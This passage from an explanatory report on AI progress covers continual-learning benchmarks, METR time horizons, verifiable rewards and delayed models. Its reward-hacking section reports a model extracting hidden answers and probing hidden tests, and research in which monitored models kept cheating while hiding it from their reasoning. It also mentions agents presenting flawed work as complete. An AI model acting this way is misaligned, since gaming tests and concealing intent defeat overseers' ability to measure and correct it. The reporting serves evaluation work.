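The simplest methods don't change θ. A developer can keep the whole history in the input, and some models accept one to two million tokens. Nothing is lost until the input is full, but a longer input takes more inference compute. The model can also write notes and read them in the next session, which works if it wrote down the right things. Retrieval stores documents in a database, searches for those relevant to the current question, and adds only those to the input. It can handle far more text, but it fails when the search misses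 the right document.

Fine-tuning changes θ by training the model further on new data. In a version that needs less compute, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), developers freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones. Google lets business customers adapt Gemini this way. According to Transformer, LoRA is good for small updates but can't handle larger changes in skill.

Context distillation moves knowledge from s into θ. A trainer gives the model a document, asks it questions and records the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. The trainer then removes the document and adjusts the weights until the model gives nearly the same probabilities without it. Lampinen considers this an effective way to build skills into the weights, but points out that nobody can distil every context a model sees.

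Nested Learning changes the architecture itself. In a standard language model, the attention layers respond to every token, while the feedforward layers, which hold much of the long-term knowledge, never change after training. Behrouz and colleagues describe these as update frequencies of infinity and zero, and add memory blocks that update at several speeds in between. The fast blocks adapt to recent text but soon lose what they learned, which the model can partly recover from the slow blocks because they change rarely. Their model, HOPE, combines this memory with a component that learns how to update itself.

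Behrouz and colleagues tested HOPE on learning a new language, recognising new categories and answering questions about unfamiliar text, and reported promising results. But the models had only 760 million to 1.3 billion parameters, according to the site Transformer. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the site that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". He said people still have to feed it neatly packaged data, whereas a human-level learner would collect its own data and work out what problem it was facing. Behrouz also doubted that the method would be enough.

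### Does experience improve the results?

A high score doesn't show that a model learned anything during a test, since it may have been that good from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system on the same problems in two ways, once with its history and once starting afresh on every problem. With S for the score with history, F for the score from a fresh start, and M for the maximum:

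gain = (S − F) / (M − F)

A system that scores 0.40 from a fresh start and 0.55 with its history, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%, because the improvement of 0.15 is a quarter of the 0.60 between its fresh-start score and a perfect score.

In one of the benchmark's six domains, a model answers 40 questions about a database with disguised table names and inconsistent formats. For example, some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The model scores higher if it uses fewer queries, so remembering how the tables work helps. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the model has learned becomes wrong. The table shows the average gain across all six domains for some of the systems.

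| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Gain (95% interval) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which compresses long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
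| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| ACE, an edited list of advice | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history beats systems built to manage memory. That holds for the notepad and ACE, but Mem0 did just as well as the full history with the same model. Results varied a lot by task. Claude Code gained 65% in sales forecasting and 44% with the database. In a task on disease outbreaks, no system learned much, although experts had confirmed there was a pattern to find. Systems commonly failed by forming a wrong belief early and keeping it despite feedback.

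*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of comparison to machine-learning research. Five AI agents worked through series of related modelling problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, code and files from problem to problem, while another started each problem afresh. A quarter of the way through the allotted time, the copies with experience led by 24.0 points on a 100-point scale, but their lead had shrunk to 1.2 points by the deadline.

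Only Sonnet 4.6 had a clearly better final result, by 7.6 points. The other four agents finished within a point of their fresh copies. When the researchers corrected for how early each agent produced its first working solution and how good that solution was, the advantage disappeared for all five. Experience gave the agents an earlier or better first working solution, but it didn't make them better at improving it.

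Even the gain in speed is uncertain for some of the agents. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison only for GPT-5.6-Sol, whose speed gain varied by up to 7.1 points between repeats. They call this variation small, but the agent's average gain was only 6.1 points. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 each gained about 21 points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

They also tested the effect of notes alone. The agent started each problem in a fresh session, with cards summarising earlier experiments on related problems, cards from unrelated problems, or no cards. For three of the four agents described, relevant cards gave a better first solution than irrelevant ones but made the search slower overall. For two agents, relevant and irrelevant cards improved the final result by about the same amount. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from reading careful notes on any topic.

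*Continual Learning Exam* is larger but has no comparison with a fresh start. It contains 120 professional tasks with five levels each, and a system has to pass one level to unlock the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the levels and completed 23.33% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try after a failure. These figures can't show how well it learned, because a system that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each level would complete 24% of the tasks. The team acknowledges that measuring what retained knowledge contributes would require a matched run with resets.

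The exam is more informative about the software around the model, which decides what to store and when to show it. Given feedback and a second try, the same six models passed an average of 28.17% of levels with one such program and 16.75% with another. Memory may explain only part of that difference, since the programs also handle tools and files. *SCLATE* (2026), a platform for running such tests over simulated days and weeks, found that models also differ widely in how they use the same memory system. A score for "notes" therefore applies only to the model and note-taking method tested.

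### Notes compared with changes to the weights

All of those experiments kept the weights frozen. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington et al., 2026) compared eight methods on the small open model Qwen3-8B, including several that change the weights. The model was trained in stages and tested on every stage after each one. If R(i, k) is the accuracy on stage k after training up to stage i, and K is the last stage, then R(K, k) − R(k, k) is the change in accuracy on stage k between training on it and the end, which is negative if the model has forgotten some of it. R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k) measures how much the earlier stages improved accuracy on stage k before the model trained on it.

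The first test used three unrelated tasks, with 500 training examples for each: using software tools, answering questions about financial reports, and biology. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, raised the finance score by almost 40% and then lost nearly all the gain during the biology stage. GEPA doesn't change the model's weights, so restoring the old instructions would have restored the score. SDFT, which fine-tunes the model while pulling it towards its previous version, was the only method that ended at or above the starting level on all three tasks.

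SDFT did badly when facts changed. The researchers took monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and asked about facts that had changed and facts that had not. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, at only 0.24, and its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. RL with GRPO improved less on the changed facts, but it was the only weight-changing method that didn't improve on them at the expense of the unchanged facts.

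In the third test, the model read company filings from 2015 to 2020 in order and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. GRPO got worse, probably because so many of the outcomes it rewarded were due to luck. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose from about 50% to 62%. The 62% is weak evidence because only one future year was left to predict near the end of the series, and if most shares moved the same way that year, a model could score well by always giving the same answer.

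The last test had models carry out chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, where each step depended on the one before. Giving a larger Qwen model a list of advice from earlier attempts raised its success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on the same chains from zero to 40.0%. But the fine-tuned model learned to imitate successful runs by a stronger model, so its improvement doesn't show that it could learn from its own experience.

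### Could a model with good notes pass?

All of these studies count an improvement as learning, no matter where the system stores what it learned. A model could therefore pass any of them by keeping good notes, and notes are the only way to learn in *Continual Learning Exam*, which keeps the weights frozen. In one task in *Continual Learning Bench*, a model uses 90 scans to map which radio channels are in use. Some transmitters go silent for long periods, so the model has to remember them. A list of 13 channels is enough, and a human analyst would also write one down.

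Harrington and colleagues conclude that changing a model's instructions is not enough in most of their settings. Their results support this for one small model with its reasoning mode switched off. But they didn't test ordinary retrieval, and the obvious way to answer a question about a changed Wikipedia fact is to look it up. The case for changing the weights is stronger in the share-price test, because a faint pattern spread over many filings is hard to write down as instructions. In that test, GEPA's instructions turned into generic tips on financial analysis. However, the share-price test also has the least reliable numbers.

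Asawa and colleagues, by contrast, tested frontier models but no method that updates the weights. So none of these studies shows a frontier model failing with the best available notes and then succeeding after its weights were changed. Outside researchers would struggle to run such an experiment, because they can change the weights of the leading closed models only in the limited ways that the developers allow.

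### The dispute over learning on the job

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that people are valuable workers because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each small part of their job. He describes a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looks like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel answers that it wouldn't be worth the trouble, because the model would have to fit the way that lab prepares its slides, and next week the lab would need something else.

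The experiments partly support Patel. The disguised database is a fair stand-in for a workplace with its own conventions, and the systems did learn some of these without a training pipeline. But the best system closed only a quarter of the gap across the six domains, and it kept making mistakes that a few corrections should have fixed. Patel also relies on the claim that people learn such things from very little experience. That is plausible, but these studies compare AI systems with one another and don't show how people would have done.

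Companies pay for RL environments that teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. Patel also argues that this would be pointless if models were about to learn such things by themselves. This argument is weaker, because a company that expects better learners in three years still wants a product to sell now, and teaching everyone's model to use a browser once is more efficient than having each copy learn it separately. Patel accepts the second point for common tools, but says most jobs depend on skills specific to one company.

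Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, thinks developers only need to keep scaling to get something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". Qin and colleagues' results give this view some support. On standard modelling problems, the better model, Opus 5, scored 79.9 without any experience of earlier problems, while Sonnet 4.6 reached only about 77.9 with it.

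Stronger models aren't necessarily better learners, though. In *Continual Learning Bench*, with the full history in context, Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, compared with 25.4% for the smaller Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%, compared with 16.4% for the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Pretraining can't teach a model a convention that exists only inside one company, so for that kind of knowledge Lambert's argument depends on models getting better at using context. These comparisons don't show that stronger models do this automatically.

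A reader of Patel's essay suggests that thousands of copies of a model could work in different places, notice which skills they lack, build training environments for those skills and update the shared model. Each skill might take a thousand times more data than a person needs, but the group could still learn faster. This approach would use more compute to make up for poor sample efficiency, and it needs many similar jobs to learn from. It suits accounting better than work on one laboratory's slides, of which there may be only a few hundred.

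The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a different claim, that models without continual learning could still transform the world. None of these experiments can refute that. Lampinen partly agrees, since he doesn't consider continual learning necessary for any particular goal. A mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model, but the model can still find something new in it.

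Lampinen's main criticism is that the research field spent years on the wrong problems. It studied forgetting in small networks, and scale and pretraining then removed much of the difficulty. He thinks the remaining problem is cumulative learning, in which each thing learned makes the next easier to learn. Harrington and colleagues' results only partly support the view that forgetting is now a smaller problem. A fairly simple method kept all three skills in their first test, but it halved the score on facts that hadn't changed in their Wikipedia test. Their 8-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, so forgetting may be milder in frontier models, though it hasn't disappeared everywhere.

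Lampinen's claim about cumulative learning has better support. The research agents started faster after working on earlier problems but improved no better from there, and relevant notes didn't reliably lead to better final results. Lampinen suggests that combining notes, retrieval and distillation may be enough, with cost as the main obstacle. Alternatively, he suggests, models may need to work without a sharp boundary between context and weights, which is roughly what Nested Learning attempts.

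### What happens inside the laboratories

Developers can run experiments that outsiders can't, such as retraining a frontier model every week on its own recent work, or distilling thousands of conversations into its weights and testing it on the next thousand. They don't have to publish the results, and are even less likely to publish failures than successes. Staff at Anthropic have said publicly that learning after training may be an easier problem than it looks, but they haven't published the evidence.

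The published tests are also short. *Continual Learning Bench* has tens of problems in a series and Qin and colleagues use three to five, whereas an employee learns over months. Short tests probably favour keeping the full history, because it still fits in the input. A method that moves experience into the weights would help most once the history no longer fits, and these tests mostly end before then.

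A developer could also decide not to release a method that works. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests may no longer be valid if a model keeps learning after them. If each customer's copy had its own changing weights, the developer would have to keep testing every copy, and each round of tests would also take compute.

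## Tests of long tasks, reliability and work that is hard to grade

Memory between sessions matters less if a model can finish a whole job in one session. To do that, it may have to take hundreds of steps, notice its own mistakes and judge when the work is good enough. Developers have made fast progress on long jobs that a program can check, but it is much less clear that the same training will make models good at other jobs.

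### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known test of long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The test measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported a horizon of about 110 minutes at 50% success for OpenAI's o3.

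METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR has over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a program can score. It pays professionals with about five years of experience to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one, two and four hours give two hours. For some tasks it has no reliable times and relies on expert estimates. It then runs the model six times on each task, looks for cheating, and fits a curve to the results:

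p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

These two points can be far apart. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those values imply a shallow curve, with a k of about 0.58. On that curve, the model would complete 43% of eight-hour tasks, but its 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because the measurement would require many more very short tasks and could be spoiled by a few broken ones.

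A model with a two-hour horizon can have a success rate far from 50% on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals are new to each task, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project would often be much faster.

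### Recent values and the 16-hour limit

The intervals have widened as the horizons have grown:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | upper end above 20 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |

The first row comes from METR's evaluation of that model for OpenAI. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the figures for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR has more often had to guess how long those take people. To place the 50% point, METR also needs tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*), so the data gave little basis for an upper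 limit.

METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026. That change alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026). METR called even the larger suite nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The AI critic Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the suite is running out of long enough tasks only at the 50% success level, and that anyone who cares about reliability should look at 80% or 95%. This is a good point. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours, which is well inside the range METR can measure.

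On 20 November 2026, METR published a new set of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and some that are more open-ended. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding.

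### Compounding error and repair

The earlier calculation, in which 99% success per step gives only 37% over 100 steps, assumes that the steps are independent and that every mistake is fatal. If an agent notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes, then with an error rate e and n steps

success = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

With e at 1% and 100 steps, repairing half the mistakes raises the success rate to 61%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%. A developer can therefore make long tasks far more reliable without improving individual steps. Better recovery from mistakes seems to explain part of the growth in horizons. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) said agents struggled more with stringing actions together than with single steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes,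 along with better reasoning and tool use.

The figures for Opus 4.5 also don't fit independent errors well. If the model ran the same risk of failure in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, about a third of its 50% horizon. The measured value was 27 minutes. The model failed more short tasks than constant risk predicts and, according to the fitted curve, fewer long ones. Repairing errors could explain some of its success on long tasks. Its failures on short tasks suggest that it can't do some kinds of work at any length, as with the third of tasks on which GPT-5 always failed. Making fewer errors per step wouldn't help much with those tasks.

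METR's tasks also differ from real work in that very few of them punish a single mistake, according to METR's own list of differences, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. An agent can rerun a failed test many times, but it can't unsend an email or easily restore a customer's deleted database. For steps like these, r is close to zero, and the simple calculation is about right again. The benchmark's ranking of models broadly matches other evidence, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that we learn almost nothing of substance from it, even if the hours it reports don't carry over to office work.

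### Why training favours work that a program can check

RL needs a score for every attempt, and a training run may include millions of attempts. A test suite scores code in seconds, gives the same result each time, and usually gives better work a higher score. A proof checker does the same for formal mathematics. These verifiable rewards are why models have improved so quickly at coding and maths.

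Many jobs have no such check. It may take a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and by then the model that chose it is obsolete. Two good editors can disagree about the same essay. Even when a long project clearly fails, the final score doesn't show which of its several hundred steps caused the failure.

One substitute is a learned reward model. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which they would prefer, and RL then trains the main model to score highly on that network. But the network only approximates people's preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised against a smaller model, its score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at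 first and then fell, so more RL compute past that point made the answers worse.

Developers can also ask a language model to grade each answer directly. This is cheap and flexible, but a single overall mark is vague and a grader can be swayed by length or a confident tone. Rubrics make the grading more specific. For a medical question, one criterion might be that the answer tells the patient to go to hospital, and another that it gives the right dose. If c is 1 for each criterion the answer meets and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight of that criterion, the reward is

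reward = sum of (w × c) / sum of w

Gunjal and colleagues tested this in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) and found relative gains of roughly 30% on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, over training with a single overall mark. But HealthBench also uses rubrics and a model grader, so the result shows that a model can learn to satisfy rubrics, not that doctors would prefer its advice. Writing a rubric also requires knowing what a good answer contains, and nobody knows that for a new research question.

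### Does skill on checkable tasks carry over?

If RL on code and maths also improved judgment, developers would need fewer of these substitutes. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 open models that had received extra reasoning training and found that most of those that improved at maths gained little elsewhere. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on maths alone, using two methods. RL also improved its performance in other areas, whereas training it to imitate written solutions often damaged its general abilities.

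*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that transfer also depends on pretraining. The model improved at maths, code and science when it trained on other subjects. Logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables are rarer in pretraining data, and the model mostly needed direct training on them to improve. All six subjects had checkable answers, so the experiment gives little evidence about essays or research plans.

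In one of METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor wasn't surprised by the weak results on open-ended tasks. These tests show a gap between coding and judgment at one point in time. They can't show whether RL on code has been narrowing that gap, which would require comparing models with and without the training.

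In OpenAI's data from its own staff, how easily work can be checked doesn't by itself predict where agents fail. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents finished unaided 79% of real research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents therefore did better at communication than at writing code to serve models, although code is generally easier to check. The coding tasks may be harder, and people may accept a mediocre summary more readily than software that crashes.

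The time-horizon method shows similar growth in some other fields, though the horizons themselves differ greatly in length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied it to areas such as self-driving and computer use, often with less reliable data than METR's own. Those tests also covered only tasks that could be scored. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before, but cautioned that the index behind this estimate also measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real gain (reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

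### Reward hacking

Even an automated check can reward the wrong thing. A model that has to pass a test suite might find the file with the expected answers and copy them instead of writing correct code. Researchers call this reward hacking.

The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026) shows how much this can distort a measurement. On METR's standard setup, the model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model it had tested. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

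| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same model and the same runs. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the tasks honestly, which METR can't know. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considers none of the three figures robust and used other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

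It adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how much a model cheats. Some of the difference between models may therefore come from the test setup.

The consequences are worse for training, because RL reinforces whatever scored well, so an exploit that works becomes more likely on the next attempt. Developers can close each loophole they find, but a better model finds subtler ones. They could also have a monitor read the model's written reasoning and penalise any plan to cheat. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), and under heavy training of this kind the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. METR therefore praises OpenAI for not training against Sol's reasoning, and says it would worry more if future models showed far fewer bad habits, since they might have learned to hide them.

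When the grader is another model, a model may hack the test simply by writing what the grader scores highly. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at satisfying an AI grader and poor at working out what the user wanted. This impression comes from his own use and other people's complaints, but it is what we would expect from a model overoptimised against a grader.

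### Confident error

An agent can correct a mistake only if it detects that something may be wrong. Language models often produce false statements with complete confidence, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) gives a two-part explanation.

Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people, so a model can't work them out from other facts during pretraining. According to the paper, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Adding more text helps with one of these facts only if the text repeats it.

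Scoring then keeps the problem alive. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can gain a point and can't lose one, so the best strategy is always to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold T in the question and deducting T/(1 − T) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points, and a model that is right with probability p can expect

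p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

That is positive only if p is above 75%, so a model that knows its own odds will answer exactly when it should.

OpenAI illustrated the effect with two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

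Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, tried a similar scoring rule later in 2025. Its AA-Omniscience test has 6,000 questions and deducts as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. On a scale from −100 to 100, the best model at launch, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. Most leading models would have done better by leaving every question blank, which scores zero. Newer models may well do better. The test also covers recall of facts, which matters less to an agent that can look things up.

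On long tasks, a false claim to have finished is the more worrying kind of confident error. OpenAI's researchers say that work their agents present as complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct, according to TechRadar. A 46% success rate does little harm if the failures are obvious, but if they aren't, someone has to check all the work, including the 46% that is correct.

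### Tests on real work

OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks are the best public data on how time horizons compare with a working day. Between March and October 2026, agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate, so part of the rise may not come from better models.

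Naam argues that these data refute the popular charts. He estimates that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 9 minutes at Google and, after some adjustments in the agents' favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts predict.

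A rough check supports him on the 80% horizon but not on the 50% one. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks, with each group placed at the geometric middle of its range, gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this fit, the 50% horizon doubled roughly every five months, close to the pace on benchmarks, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The second row is less reliable because it is extrapolated to well below two hours from only two data points. But agents that complete a growing share of the hard tasks while still failing many of the easy ones would produce this pattern.

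The gap in absolute length is also smaller than it looks. Naam notes that an expert may do METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. Even after dividing by ten, the benchmark values are three or four times too long, a large error for anyone planning a project around them.

Real software also has to be updated as requirements change, but in most coding tests the agent writes a program only once. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) made agents keep extending their own code as the requirements changed, through 196 checkpoints in 36 problems. The best of 15 agents passed 14.8% of the checkpoints, and none completed a whole problem. The agents' code was 2.3 times as wordy as the code in 473 human-written projects, and its complexity was about twice as concentrated in a few places. The human projects also got worse over time, but less often and by less than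 the agents' code.

Errors of this kind compound even while the tests pass, because a clumsy design can work today and make the next change harder. A verifiable reward for passing today's tests does not discourage such designs. Developers could train on sequences of changes like these, and since programs can score the checkpoints, this looks more like a gap in the training tasks than a missing method. The scores date from March 2026, before the strongest current models came out.

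METR has also tried scoring research by the size of the improvement instead of pass or fail. Its expenditure horizon, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The test used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each further 1% gain. Six models started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and above that budget a human researcher would achieve more for the same money. The human cost is very uncertain because it is based on two interviews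 and a rough model-generated estimate, and the test covers only one, heavily optimised problem.

Open-ended research often has no single number to improve. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and they often need close supervision. OpenAI's researchers say the agents lack "research taste". Those who worked on pretraining credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Some said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights (Infobae).

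### Benchmarks that fell within months

Models improved quickly on ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests that sceptics have cited as proof that current methods had reached a limit. When it came out in March 2025, ordinary language models scored zero and reasoning models scored in single digits, although people could solve its puzzles. Eleven months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1%.

Test designers also misjudge what models will be able to do. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. The designers hadn't planted a route into the network, so a model had to find its own. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra, released later the same year, broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five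 hours*. A typical Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

A solved benchmark proves that a model can do those tasks under those conditions, and it refutes the claim that the tasks required a new idea. The model may still be unreliable at similar work in settings with different rules, and it may have benefited from training on very similar problems. The test is also no longer useful for comparing the best models, since two models that both score 98% may differ a great deal on harder tasks.

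An unsolved benchmark is weaker evidence of a missing ability than it seems. Developers raised scores on ARC-AGI-2 from zero per cent within a year by using larger models, more RL and longer thinking. The low scores on SlopCodeBench and METR's judgment tasks could rise through the same methods. Developers can train against SlopCodeBench's automatic checkpoints, but METR's staff still have to read each proposal in its evaluation-design task, so training on that task would be far more expensive.

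## Cases of models that were delayed, held back or shelved

Benchmarks can only test models that exist, but when a developer delays or drops a model, outsiders sometimes learn what stopped it. Each case is limited evidence because it covers one model and has no control for comparison. To judge a case, a reader needs to know what the developer planned, what it did instead and what reason it gave. The reader also needs to know whether anyone outside the company can confirm that reason, and whether another would fit the facts equally well.

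### Orion and Claude 3.5 Opus

Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collects press reports from late 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with their latest large training runs. The Information reported that Orion, the model OpenAI was training to succeed GPT-4, improved on it much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that a forthcoming Gemini model was falling short of Google's internal expectations and that the schedule for Claude 3.5 Opus had slipped. Anthropic had promised that model for later in 2024, then removed the promise from its website.

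SemiAnalysis, which told its readers to "ignore the scaling deniers", claimed that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and that the model had improved as scaling predicted. It said Anthropic was keeping the model in house to write training data and score answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and hinted that OpenAI was doing the same with Orion. This would have made economic sense, because few customers would pay five times as much for a large model if Anthropic could move most of its ability into a Sonnet-sized one. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its older Opus model and $15 for Sonnet.

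Later events have weakened the story. Amodei denied in January 2025 that a larger model had played any part in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a month later OpenAI released Orion after all, as GPT-4.5. But SemiAnalysis may have been right that the training runs went well. GPT-4.5's benchmark scores rose about as much as expected from its extra compute, and OpenAI has since published data on its pretraining.

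In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* the perplexity of several of the company's base models, which measures how well they predict text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads Pachocki's graph as showing that GPT-4.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.5, for which OpenAI apparently trained a new base model. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same perplexity, although almost three years separate them.

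The graph has weaknesses. OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test text, Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and a change in how the models split text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. If Mowshowitz's reading is roughly right, though, OpenAI made Orion much better at predicting text, but users gained disappointingly little from this. OpenAI then got more from RL on smaller models, which were also cheaper to run.

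### Llama 4 Behemoth

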